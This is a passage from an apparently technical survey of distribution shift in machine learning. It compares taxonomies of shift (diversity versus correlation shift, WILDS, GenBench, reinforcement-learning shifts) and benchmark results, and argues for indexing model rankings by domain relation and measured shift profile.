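One of their datasets, CelebA, provides a real example. The task is to tell whether the person in a celebrity portrait is blond. In the source, 5.7% of the men and 94.3% of the women are blond. In the target, half of each group is. Men make up half of both domains, so the square root is 0.5 for each gender. The probability of "blond" changes by 0.443 for each gender, and so does the probability of "not blond", so

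D_cor = ½ × (0.5 × 0.886 + 0.5 × 0.886) ≈ 0.44.

Gender adds nothing to D_div, because both domains include men and women. If 20% of the target pictures were in a style missing from the source, that style would add ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 to D_div.

The two measures miss a third kind of change, in the proportions of subgroups that both domains contain. In the earlier example of models F and G, the share of short reviews fell from 90% to 50%, and this alone reversed the ranking. Both domains contain short and long reviews, so D_div is zero. If length has the same relation to the label in both, D_cor is zero too. A ranking can therefore change even when both measures are low.

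### Estimating the two shifts

Nobody hands an evaluator a list of the non-determining features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to find features that differ between the domains:

1. Take equally large labelled samples from the source and target, with the classes balanced. Train a network to tell which domain each example came from, using both the image and its label.
2. Extract the eight features that the network has learned for each image, and estimate the density of each domain's examples in the space of those features.
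3. Draw 10,000 points from the combined density. Where either domain's density is practically zero, add the difference between the two densities to the diversity shift. Where both are clearly above zero, add the difference in label probabilities to the correlation shift.
4. Repeat with five sets of starting weights and data splits, and average the results.

The table gives their estimates, with standard errors. The shift is between the training and test domains for the first seven datasets, and from ImageNet for ImageNetV2.

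| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | camera location | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| PACS | art style | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Office-Home | picture style | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| NICO | which backgrounds go with animals and vehicles | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| CelebA | which gender goes with blond hair | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
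| Colored MNIST | which colour goes with which digits | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| ImageNetV2 | new images, same recipe | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

Most of the datasets lie close to one axis. In a basic test of the method, Ye and colleagues made the target's relation between colour and digit more like the source's, and the estimated correlation shift fell steadily from 0.67 to 0, as it should. Two general measures of the distance between distributions hardly changed.

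The estimated sizes of the shifts are less reliable than the axes used to classify them. The estimate for Camelyon17 exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1, and its error is nearly as large as the estimate itself. On PACS, individual estimates of diversity shift ranged from 0.49 to 2.68, depending on the network, the test domain and the data split. The estimate for CelebA is 0.29, well below the 0.44 that follows from gender alone.

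A large correlation shift does not necessarily mean that rankings will change. The estimate for ImageNetV2 is almost as high as that for Colored MNIST, yet Recht and colleagues found that dozens of models kept nearly the same order on ImageNetV2. Part of its estimate may be noise, because ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class. Ye and colleagues themselves say that the measures do not indicate how difficult a target is.

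### Which algorithms lead under each shift

Ye and colleagues then compared ordinary training with 15 specialised algorithms on seven of the datasets, four dominated by diversity shift and three by correlation shift. On each dataset, an algorithm gained a point if its accuracy was above the error bar of ordinary training and lost a point if it was below it. The table gives average accuracy, with the total score in brackets. The last column leaves out Colored MNIST.

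| Algorithm | Diversity shift, four datasets | Correlation shift, three datasets | CelebA and NICO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | **71.1** (+2) | 61.4 (−1) | **80.1** |
| MMD | 69.7 (+2) | 68.5 (−1) | 77.5 |
| SagNet | 70.4 (+1) | 62.0 (−2) | 77.8 |
| Ordinary training | 70.5 (0) | 63.1 (0) | 79.7 |
| IRM | 70.3 (−1) | **73.0** (0) | 79.4 |
| VREx | 70.0 (−1) | 71.7 (+1) | 79.4 |
| Group DRO | 68.9 (−1) | 63.7 (+1) | 79.3 |

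By this score, no algorithm beat ordinary training in both groups. RSC, MMD and SagNet did better under diversity shift and worse under correlation shift, while VREx and Group DRO did the opposite. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test algorithms on both kinds of dataset and find out which shift they face before choosing an algorithm.

The leads are mostly small, though. RSC's advantage under diversity shift was 0.6 points. MMD beat ordinary training on three of the four datasets but had a lower average because it scored more than four points lower on Terra Incognita. Under correlation shift, nearly all the large differences came from Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 60.2%, VREx 56.3% and ordinary training 29.9%. RSC, which also led under diversity shift, had the highest average on the two photographic datasets.

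In the published accuracies, algorithm rankings are no more similar between datasets in the same group than between datasets in different groups, as they should be if the type of shift determined the ranking. Across all 16 algorithms, rho averages about 0.03 for pairs of datasets in the same group and 0.11 for pairs in different groups. The highest value, 0.69, is between Terra Incognita and NICO, which are in different groups. Many of the algorithms have accuracies too close to separate, so noise could hide some dependence on the type of shift.

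Ye and colleagues also trained four of the algorithms on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNetV2. Ordinary training came first with 32.4% and RSC last with 28.3%, roughly the reverse of the algorithms' order under diversity shift. Ye and colleagues take this as support for their view, but they do not give the scores on ImageNet itself, where the order may well have been the same.

### Equal tuning

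For Colored MNIST and CelebA, Ye and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings using labelled data from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already shown how much the way settings are chosen matters. In their test suite, DomainBed, they tried 20 random settings per test domain for ordinary training and for each of eight specialised algorithms. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks, and chose the best settings in three ways.

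| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets | Best specialised algorithm | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source data | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| A source domain left out of training | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Target data | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No specialised algorithm beat ordinary training's average accuracy by more than a point. IRM, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain, beat ordinary training by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST, but only when settings were chosen using target labels. The lead disappeared when settings were chosen using held-out source data, so a team without target labels could not count on it. Models with high source accuracy on Colored MNIST tend to rely heavily on colour, so choosing settings by source accuracy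 favours the wrong ones.

The averages do not rule out that the best algorithm depends on the type of shift. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the domain affects how images relate to labels. A method that helped only under that kind of shift would improve results on only one of the seven. They also do not claim that the specialised algorithms can never improve on ordinary training.

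### Unseen domains and changed proportions

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or demographic groups:

P = Σ_d q_d · P_d,

where P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d is its share. The P_d stay fixed, and only the shares change between training and testing. In *domain generalization*, every test domain has a share of zero in training. In *subpopulation shift*, training includes every test domain, but in different proportions. Some datasets combine the two. The satellite images, for example, come from later years but from the same regions of the world.

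Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with three algorithms designed for different settings: CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of features similar across domains; IRM, described above; and Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst domain. The scores below are from five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Setting | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
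| iWildCam (wildlife) | unseen cameras | 31.0 | **32.8** | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | unseen hospital | **70.3** | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | changed proportions | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | **70.0** |
| FMoW (satellite images) | both | **32.3** | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon reviews | both | **53.8** | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |

Group DRO led by 14 points on CivilComments but did not beat ordinary training on any of the other nine datasets. This is limited evidence that the best algorithm depends on the setting, because CivilComments is the only dataset with subpopulation shift alone and the metric also changes with the setting. CivilComments is scored by accuracy on the worst group, which is close to what Group DRO optimizes, while Camelyon17 is scored by average accuracy. CORAL and IRM improved on CivilComments only because their implementations sampled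 the smallest groups more often in training.

Other choices can matter more than the algorithm. Ordinary training scored 70.3% on Camelyon17 here, but 94.7% in Ye and colleagues' experiments, where 15 of the 16 algorithms scored between 93.5% and 95.5%. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference.

### Three shifts under controlled conditions

The datasets in these comparisons differ in many ways besides the type of shift. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, removed much of this problem by creating three shifts from each of six image datasets. They chose one attribute as the label and another as a nuisance. In dSprites, a set of simple drawings, these are shape and colour. In the target, every combination of the two is equally common. The sources differ:

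- *Spurious correlation*: label and nuisance go together, so that most hearts are red and most ellipses are blue.
- *Low-data drift*: some nuisance values are rare, so that only a handful of shapes are red.
- *Unseen data shift*: some nuisance values are missing, so that no shape is red.

With one label y and one nuisance attribute a, P(y) = Σ_a P(y|a) · P(a). Spurious correlation changes P(y|a), while low-data drift and unseen data shift change P(a). Unseen data shift is the extreme case of low-data drift, in which some values of a are absent from the training data.

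Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, including several network architectures, ways of altering training images, and specialised algorithms. The best method varied with the type of shift. CycleGAN, which learns to change the nuisance value in an image, did best under spurious correlation, and pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift. Under unseen data shift, the best methods were pretraining and standard image alterations such as cropping and flipping.

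But the best method also varied between datasets with the same shift. Under unseen data shift, pretraining performed best on the artificial images but not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. Randomly altering colours was essential on two of the artificial datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, where colour carries information about the tissue. When the label and the nuisance were swapped, so that models had to recognise colour in unseen shapes instead of shape in unseen colours, every method was perfect. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone.

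They also say that, contrary to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed study, methods have improved on ordinary training. However, the large gains came mainly from pretraining and image alterations, which DomainBed's version of ordinary training already included. Specialised algorithms brought limited gains in both studies, so the two results are closer than they first appear.

### Four subpopulation shifts

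*Change is Hard* (2023) divides subpopulation shift into four types. Two closely match the shifts of Wiles and colleagues. These are *spurious correlations* and *attribute generalization*, in which an attribute is missing from the source. The other two are *attribute imbalance*, in which some attributes are rare in training, and *class imbalance*, in which some labels are rare. A model trained on few examples of a class tends to predict that class too rarely. Attribute imbalance is defined with no class bias so that its effect can be studied separately.

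Real data often combine several types of shift. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the three types from Wiles and colleagues and calls cases "unique" when one attribute shifts and all the others are evenly distributed. A ranking from such a test may not hold when, for example, data come from a new hospital and also include more patients with a rare condition.

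### What has changed since 2021

These comparisons of algorithms date from 2020 and 2021. The image networks were mostly ResNets, either pretrained on ImageNet or not pretrained at all. Today's pretrained models are trained on far more data, which may include backgrounds or styles that were new to the ResNets. If it does, the same dataset would involve much less diversity shift. The published rankings are therefore poor evidence about which algorithm works best with a current model.

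*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested diversity shift on tables of numbers. The researchers cut connected regions out of 40 datasets, trained two models on the remaining data and tested them on the missing regions, which an automated search made progressively harder. One model was LightGBM, a tree ensemble, and the other added together smooth curves fitted to single features and pairs of features. The smooth model lost significantly less performance (p = 0.006), which is plausible because smooth curves can continue across a gap. The study did not test correlation shift, so the result does not show whether the better model depends on the type of shift.

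### One dataset under several schemes

Camelyon17 appears in several of these studies, and the schemes classify it consistently. The table compares it with CelebA and the made-up reviews, assuming that in each case the same input would get the same label in both domains. The last row uses the definitions from *GeSS* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of scientific data.

| Scheme | Camelyon17: new hospital | CelebA: blond hair no longer goes with gender | Reviews: short ones fall from 90% to 50% |
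|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and labels | covariate shift | covariate shift | covariate shift |
| Ye and colleagues | diversity shift | correlation shift | neither |
| Koh and colleagues | domain generalization | subpopulation shift | subpopulation shift |
| Wiles and colleagues | unseen data shift | spurious correlation | low-data drift |
| *Change is Hard* | attribute generalization | spurious correlations | attribute imbalance |
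| Zou and colleagues | covariate shift | covariate shift | covariate shift |

The feature-based schemes separate three cases that the scheme based on inputs and labels groups together as covariate shift. All of them classify Camelyon17 as having something new in the target, and all except Koh and colleagues' scheme classify CelebA as having a changed association. They differ most in how they classify the reviews.

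Papers define some of these terms differently. Koh and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" only when every test domain also occurs in training. *Change is Hard* also uses the term when the test data have attributes absent from training, which Koh and colleagues would call domain generalization. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, but under Ye and colleagues' formula, the change in the reviews is a covariate shift with no diversity shift.

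The term "concept shift" causes the most confusion. Zou and colleagues first define it in the usual way, but their formal definition is a change in P(Y|X_c), where X_c is the part of the input that determines the label. CelebA has no concept shift by that definition, because blond hair is labelled "blond" in both domains and only P(Y|gender) changes. Yet their comparison of benchmarks lists OoD-Bench as including concept shift, presumably because it includes correlation shift.

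The difference affects whether a team should collect target labels. A model that ignores gender can do well in both CelebA domains without any new labels. One of Zou and colleagues' own datasets has concept shift in the strict sense. It contains porous crystals whose electronic band gap was calculated in two ways, and the less computationally demanding method tends to underestimate it. The same crystal therefore has different labels in the source and target, and no choice of input features can correct for that. Zou and colleagues found that methods using a few target labels had an advantage under concept shift, particularly when the overall distribution of labels changed a lot.

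Researchers disagree about how to classify the shift in Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues treat it as correlation shift under a fixed labelling rule, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that the domain changes the true relation between image and label. Stating which probability changes, such as P(digit class | colour), avoids the ambiguity.

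## Describing how two datasets are related

A team comparing two datasets usually knows how they were collected, but not how much they differ. A *domain relation* describes how the source and target are related in origin, for example "the same kind of scan from another hospital". The team can normally determine it from the datasets' documentation. A *shift profile* lists how much of each kind of shift separates the two datasets, as measured with methods such as DISDE.

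Describing a dataset as coming from "another hospital" does not specify how much it differs from the first hospital's data. Two hospitals that share scanners and labelling guidelines may produce almost interchangeable data, while two others may differ in both.

A shared task name guarantees even less. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on 128 examples from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They then tested the models on SNLI and on seven other datasets for the same task. The table shows two of the models and six of the datasets. The last column, calculated from the published averages, gives the rho between all seven models' rankings on SNLI and on the other dataset.

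| Tested on | OPT 30B | OLMo2 7B | Rho with SNLI ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | **96.1%** | 90.6% | – |
| MNLI | **86.0%** | 70.7% | 0.93 |
| RTE | **70.7%** | 61.0% | 0.86 |
| SciTail | **76.8%** | 56.9% | 0.54 |
| HANS | 58.8% | **61.8%** | 0.29 |
| PAWS | 49.7% | **64.6%** | −0.11 |

Random guessing scores 50% on every dataset. All four OPT models scored close to that on PAWS, so their order there isn't meaningful. But OLMo2 7B's 15-point lead over OPT 30B on PAWS is large compared with the standard deviation across each model's three training runs, which was about four points.

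Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether success on one shifted dataset goes with success on another. They tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning, removed the part of each score that in-domain accuracy could predict, and correlated what was left. For the same pair of datasets, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Many of the scores were close to chance, so noise may explain some of this inconsistency. Still, the result does not support using one inference dataset as a substitute for the others.

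### The GenBench taxonomy

The most detailed scheme for describing such experiments is GenBench, which Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) introduced in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. It has five axes. The last column applies them to one of the experiments above, in which Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OPT on SNLI and tested it on HANS.

| Axis | Possible values | SNLI → HANS |
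|---|---|---|
| Motivation | practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness | practical |
| Type of generalization | compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness | robustness |
| Type of shift | covariate, label, full, assumed, multiple | covariate |
| Source of the shift | natural, split, generated, fully generated | generated |
| Locus of the shift | train–test, fine-tune train–test, pretrain–train, pretrain–test, multiple | fine-tune train–test |

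The *type of generalization* is the ability a test is meant to measure. Compositional tests require a model to combine familiar parts in new ways, and structural tests require it to handle new grammatical forms. HANS is a robustness test because it checks whether a model relies on accidental patterns in its training data.

The *source* of a shift is how the difference between the datasets arose. A natural shift is a difference between two existing collections, such as news and fiction. In a split, researchers divide one natural collection by a property such as sentence length. In a generated shift, they build one of the two datasets for the purpose, as McCoy and colleagues built HANS. If they build both, the data are fully generated.

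The *locus* specifies which stages of model building the shift occurs between, and therefore which stage the result is evidence about. The HANS experiment tests fine-tuning. Testing OPT on HANS without fine-tuning would make the locus pretrain–test.

A test on MNLI would have different codes. MNLI includes fiction, letters and telephone calls, so the type would be "across domains" and the source would be "natural".

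GenBench's values are broad, so "across domains" can mean something quite different from a new kind of text. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tests steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. It uses GenBench to classify the tests as practical ones of a generated covariate shift across domains, at the fine-tuning stage. But the tests varied the prompts rather than the inputs.

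### Which shifts researchers test

Hupkes and colleagues used the five axes to classify 619 experiments from 449 language-processing papers that mention generalization in their title or abstract. More than 30% of the experiments tested generalization across domains, the most common type. Almost half used natural shifts, and 11% used fully generated data. Only 3% were motivated mainly by fairness, though the keyword search may have missed other experiments that were.

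Hupkes and colleagues classified the vast majority of experiments with an identified type of shift as covariate shift. This reflects their coding convention more than the data, because they accept the common assumption that a change of domain is a covariate shift. They acknowledge that the true difference between two natural distributions is usually impossible to estimate. They use "label shift" to mean concept shift.

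The share of experiments with "assumed" shifts had grown over the previous five years. In these experiments, researchers claimed to test generalization without checking how the test data related to the training data. Most of the experiments tested pretrained models directly, and Hupkes and colleagues attribute the growth to large, often private training datasets.

GenBench does not record the size of a shift, and lists this as a limitation. Its axes for generalisation type, shift source and shift locus are useful for describing a domain relation because an evaluator can usually fill them in from the documentation. Shift type belongs in the shift profile, and should stay "unknown" until someone has measured it. The motivation axis describes the study rather than the data, so two teams could give different answers for the same pair of datasets.

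### What changes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, so there is no fixed table of inputs and labels to compare. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) ask what changes in a shift, when it changes, and what effects people observe.

To answer the first question, they divide one step of interaction into five parts. The world is in state s, the agent receives observation o and takes action a, and the world moves to state s′ and gives reward r:

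p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s, o) · p(s′|s, a) · p(r|s, a, s′).

A shift changes at least one of these factors: the starting state, the observations, the way the agent's policy is implemented, the world's dynamics, or the rewards. Ordinary learning also changes the agent's actions, but Wibowo and colleagues do not count that as a shift. They count moving obstacles as a shift only if the rule the obstacles follow changes.

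The change can happen between training and deployment, during continuing interaction, or both. Its observed effects include different trajectories and lower scores, which do not always reveal the cause. Suppose a robot starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time, but someone has mirrored the camera image, so the camera still shows "left" 70% of the time. A comparison of starting images would find no shift, although both the starting positions and the camera had changed.

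To test whether rankings depend on which part changes, Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) to reach a goal on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 attempts, they changed one part and trained the agents for another 150. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

| Part changed | What happened | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
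| None (before the change) | – | **95.8%** | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Observations | view displaced by one cell in each direction | 44.0% | 55.6% | **75.6%** |
| Starting state | start moved from the bottom to the right | 55.3% | **72.4%** | 59.3% |
| Dynamics | obstacles began to move | **80.4%** | 58.5% | 45.8% |
| Rewards | new rewards for moves, collisions and the goal | **74.7%** | 62.6% | 67.9% |
| Policy implementation | action scores rounded | **86.7%** | 82.0% | 80.7% |

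The original order reversed completely when the observations changed, but stayed the same after the changes to the dynamics and the policy implementation. Wibowo and colleagues also combine average performance, final performance and recovery speed into one score. By that score, PPO rather than DQN came first after the change to the policy implementation, so the ranking also depends on the metric.

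They report that results varied widely between runs and that several differences between the algorithms were small by comparison. PPO was also still improving when the change came, which may have helped it overtake DQN. They tested only one version of each change, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of which part changed from the effect of how much it changed.

Their analysis of an earlier benchmark suggests that the size of a shift affects how methods compare. In tasks with a robotic hand, PIE-G and SGQN had similar success rates after small changes to colours or camera position. PIE-G led by 60% to 32% after a large change in colours, but SGQN led by 51% to 16% after a large change in camera position. Both changes are visual, but the taxonomy places colour changes under the starting state and camera changes under the observations. "Robust to visual shift" would therefore be a poor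 description of either method.

### Splitting one collection by a chosen property

Natural pairs of datasets differ in many ways, so *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) divides one collection of traffic scenes by a chosen property. One function measures the property in every scene, and another selects the scenes to keep for the test. Collection methods and data format stay the same.

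They used about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which a model must predict where road users will go next. Besides a random split, they made three others:

- *BackgroundAgents* tests on the 15% of scenes with the most road users who do not affect the car's behaviour, after removing those road users.
- *EgoSafeShift* tests on the 15% of scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores for the car.
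- *Environments* tests on unusual road layouts, mostly simpler and straighter than those in training.

The table gives each model's error in metres, first on held-out scenes like those in training and then on the test scenes. Each model makes six predictions per road user, and the error is the distance from the true final position to the nearest of the six predicted ones.

| Split | Wayformer | AutoBot | MTR | SceneTransformer |
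|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | **2.31 → 2.33** | 2.52 → 2.50 | 3.32 → 3.32 | 4.28 → 4.33 |
| BackgroundAgents | **2.43 → 2.94** | 2.63 → 3.34 | 3.24 → 3.93 | 4.43 → 5.45 |
| EgoSafeShift | **2.11 → 2.36** | 2.76 → 3.35 | 3.19 → 3.52 | 3.83 → 4.14 |
| Environments | 2.72 → **2.93** | **2.53** → 3.46 | 3.24 → 3.49 | 3.88 → 4.56 |

Errors rose under all three shifts and hardly changed under the random split. But the order of the four models changed only in Environments, where AutoBot led Wayformer by 0.19 metres on familiar layouts and trailed it by 0.52 metres on new ones. This reversal depends on the metric. Wayformer also led narrowly on familiar layouts under a related metric that also penalizes low confidence in the best prediction, while AutoBot had the best collision rate throughout.

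Navarro and colleagues trained every model once per split, which leaves open how much of each difference is due to chance in training. Because they had only single runs, they attribute all the differences to the shifts. The random split shows only that sampling the test scenes adds little noise.

The splits also change more than one thing. BackgroundAgents selects unusual scenes and then edits them, so it cannot separate the effects of the two steps. Selecting the riskiest scenes probably also brings in more junctions and heavier traffic. Re-splitting a dataset removes differences in data collection, but not differences in other properties that correlate with the one used to split it.

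Controlled splits are also less realistic. A driving model trained on ordinary scenes would not be deployed only in the riskiest 15%. A move to a new city would change the roads, traffic and local driving habits together, and would still include many ordinary scenes. Hupkes and colleagues raise the same concern about language research, where more than 20% of the studies with a practical motivation used artificial splits or fully generated data. They also found very few studies that compared results on artificial and natural shifts. A controlled split is therefore better for testing a suspected cause than for choosing a model to deploy.

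### A plain scale for domain relations

None of these schemes is a quick way to describe how two datasets are related. The following four-grade scale combines the ideas above in a new way and is not an established standard. If more than one grade applies, the evaluator should use the highest and list the other differences.

| Grade | Domain relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same collection | Two parts of the Waymo scenes |
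| 2 | Same task at another site or time | Tissue slides from a new hospital |
| 3 | Same task in another subject area | Airline reviews and book reviews |
| 4 | Same task name under another labelling rule or format | Multiple-choice and cloze versions of MMLU |

The grades describe documented differences in origin. A higher grade does not necessarily mean a larger shift or a less stable ranking. The Waymo splits are all grade 1, yet one of them raised Wayformer's error by 21%. The capsule rankings also agreed less within Kvasir-Capsule (grade 1) than between Kvasir-Capsule and Galar (grade 2).

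For grade 4, the evaluator should say which rule or format changed. *The Wording Effect* (2026) provides useful categories for reworded benchmark questions: changes in wording and style, in the names or units mentioned, in tone and framing, and in how the question is organised. Adding irrelevant text belongs to the last category.

SNLI and PAWS belong in grade 4 because their labelling rules differ. SNLI tests inference, but PAWS's annotators judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, which is a stricter test. For example, "the nurse and the pilot left" implies "the pilot left" but is not a paraphrase of it. The pair is hard to place because Boglioni and colleagues include both as inference datasets. That suggests grade 3, since only SNLI's sentences describe photographs.

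Hupkes and colleagues treat PAWS as an example of covariate shift, which may be nearly right in practice. Many PAWS pairs contain almost the same words in a different order, so pairs in which one sentence implies the other but not the reverse may be rare. An evaluator could check this by having people relabel a few hundred PAWS pairs under SNLI's instructions. If few labels changed, the labelling rule would probably not explain why OLMo2 7B overtakes OPT 30B. The unusual word order could explain it, and so could PAWS examples in OLMo2's pretraining data. Boglioni and colleagues checked for such overlap, but their results were mostly inconclusive.

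HANS fits the scale less well because it was built to expose a shortcut, not to test a new site or subject area. Its labels merge two of SNLI's three categories, so the pair is technically grade 4, but that grade doesn't convey the test's purpose. Adding GenBench's source value mostly solves this, because readers can see from "grade 4, generated" that the test sentences were designed for the experiment rather than sampled from what users write.

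## Indexing results by domain relation and shift profile

A published benchmark result usually gives a model, a dataset and a score. Readers can rarely tell from it how the dataset relates to the model's training data, or what kind of shift separates the two. *Indexing* results means filing each score under that information, so that a team can look up how models did on targets like its own. The argument for indexing has four premises:

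1. Some ranking reversals are too large to be noise.
2. Which model wins depends on the kind of shift.
3. Evaluators can describe the kind of shift well enough to record it.
4. Reporting it helps people choose better models.

### Reversals too large to be noise

Some published reversals are too large to be noise. OPT 30B, for example, is five points ahead of OLMo2 7B on SNLI but 15 points behind it on PAWS. Such cases establish that real reversals happen, but not how often, because published reversals may be a biased sample if papers are more appealing when the rankings change.

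Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) provide a baseline from recommender systems in *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms*. They ranked eight algorithms on Amazon reviews from 23 product categories, changing one part of the test at a time. When they switched between two ways of dividing randomly ordered data, the rankings had an average rho of 0.83 to 0.91, depending on the metric. Testing on each user's most recent items instead of random ones changed the rankings more, with an average rho of 0.69 to 0.76.

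The scoring method mattered at least as much. Ranking the correct items against ten sampled alternatives instead of the whole catalogue gave a rho of 0.54 to 0.69 for precision, recall and AUROC when popular items were more likely to be sampled.

### Shift type as an experimental factor

The claim that the winner depends on the type of shift is harder to defend. In Ye and colleagues' results, algorithm rankings agreed no better between datasets with the same type of shift than between datasets with different types. Liu and colleagues also found that rankings varied a lot between targets when the source and task stayed the same.

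One way to test the claim is to treat shift type as a factor in an experiment. Let y(m, t) be the score of model m on target t, and let k be the target's type of shift. Then

y(m, t) = μ + α(m) + β(t) + γ(m, k) + e(m, t),

where μ is the overall average, α(m) is how good the model is in general, and β(t) is how easy the target is for all models. The interaction γ(m, k) is how much better or worse the model does under that type of shift than its general quality would suggest. The remainder e(m, t) contains noise and anything specific to that model on that target.

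Model A's lead over model B on a target is

[α(A) − α(B)] + [γ(A, k) − γ(B, k)] + [e(A, t) − e(B, t)].

The terms μ and β(t) have cancelled out, so only terms that depend on the model can change the order.

The table shows A's lead in three made-up cases, each with two targets of type I and two of type II.

| | Type I | Type II | Variation in the lead explained by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | +6, +4 | −5, −3 | 95% |
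| Case 2 | +6, −4 | +5, −3 | 0% |
| Case 3 | +12, +10 | +1, +3 | 95% |

In case 1, the average lead is 0.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 85. The averages for the two types are +5 and −4, both 4.5 points from the overall average. If every target had its type's average lead, the squared distances would add up to 4 × 4.5² = 81, so type explains 81/85 of the variation. In case 2, both types have an average lead of 1, so type explains nothing. In case 3, type explains as much as in case 1, but A leads on every target, so a strong interaction does not guarantee a reversal.

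Four targets are too few for a convincing result. There are only three ways to split them into two pairs, so randomly assigned types would explain 95% of the variation in case 1 a third of the time. With three targets of each type, the best possible split would still come up by chance one time in ten. With four of each, it would come up one time in 35, so four targets per type is about the minimum.

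Real comparisons often fall short of this. On the five WILDS datasets in the earlier table, Group DRO scored 7.1 and 1.9 points below ordinary training on the two with unseen domains, 14.0 points above it on the one with changed proportions, and 1.5 and 0.5 points below it on the two with both. Shift type explains 94% of the variation in these differences. But CivilComments is the only dataset with changed proportions alone. If the shift labels were shuffled at random among the five datasets, CivilComments would be the only dataset of its type one time in five, and type would then explain at least 91% of the variation.

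The usual types may also be too broad. "Label shift" covers a disease becoming either more common or rarer, and these changes can favour different models. "Concept shift" has the same problem. If one hospital's annotators label borderline cases positive and another's label them negative, a model that tends to predict positive may win at the first and lose at the second. In case 2, suppose the +6 and +5 come from targets where positives became more common, and the −4 and −3 from targets where they became rarer. Grouping the targets by direction would explain 99% of the variation, whereas the original types explained none.

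Evaluators must choose the groups before they see which models lead, because a grouping that fits the results is usually easy to find afterwards. So far, the evidence that model rankings depend on the shift is stronger for specific changes, such as fewer positive cases or a shortcut that stops working, than for broad types. Evaluators should therefore record "hallucinations fall from 50% to 5% of answers" rather than "label shift".

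### Telling one kind of shift from another

As with the clinic's fever records, different changes can look the same in unlabelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example from predicting churn, that is, which customers will leave a service. If recorded activity falls, a data-processing fault may have lost some of the records while customers are as loyal as before, or customers may really be less active and more likely to leave.

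The paper tests two ways of estimating a classifier's F1 on the new customers from the old customers' labels. The first gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones, and assumes that people with the same recorded features are still equally likely to leave. It was accurate when the mix of customers had changed, but its error was much larger than a baseline's when the fault was present. The second lowers the old customers' recorded activity and keeps their labels. It beat the baseline when the fault was present, but did much worse than the baseline when behaviour had changed. Both methods did worse than the baseline when the fault and the change in the mix of customers happened together.

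An evaluator who sees only the fall in activity therefore cannot tell which kind of shift occurred. A small sample of labels would often be enough to identify it, and the evaluator might find the fault sooner in the company's processing logs.

Statistical tests can help with the rest of the profile. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) introduces separate tests for changes in inputs and in outcomes, each at an overall and a more detailed level. But a test may find no change only because it has too little data. Suppose a model's error rate on comparable inputs is 10% in the source and 15% in the target. With 100 labelled examples from each, a test at the usual 5% level would miss the difference about four times in five. Evaluators should therefore record an estimate with an interval, or "unknown". They should never record "no concept shift" because a test was not significant.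 They can nearly always record the domain relation, even when they cannot measure the shift.

### Whether records lead to better choices

There is little direct evidence that people choose better models when they have this information. There is also good reason to doubt it, because a team that can measure concept shift on its target already has labels from that target and could use them to score the models directly.

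Scoring the models directly is the better option for that team. A record is more useful to people who do not have labels yet. For example, a hospital about to buy a new scanner could look up how models ranked after similar changes elsewhere to decide which ones to test.

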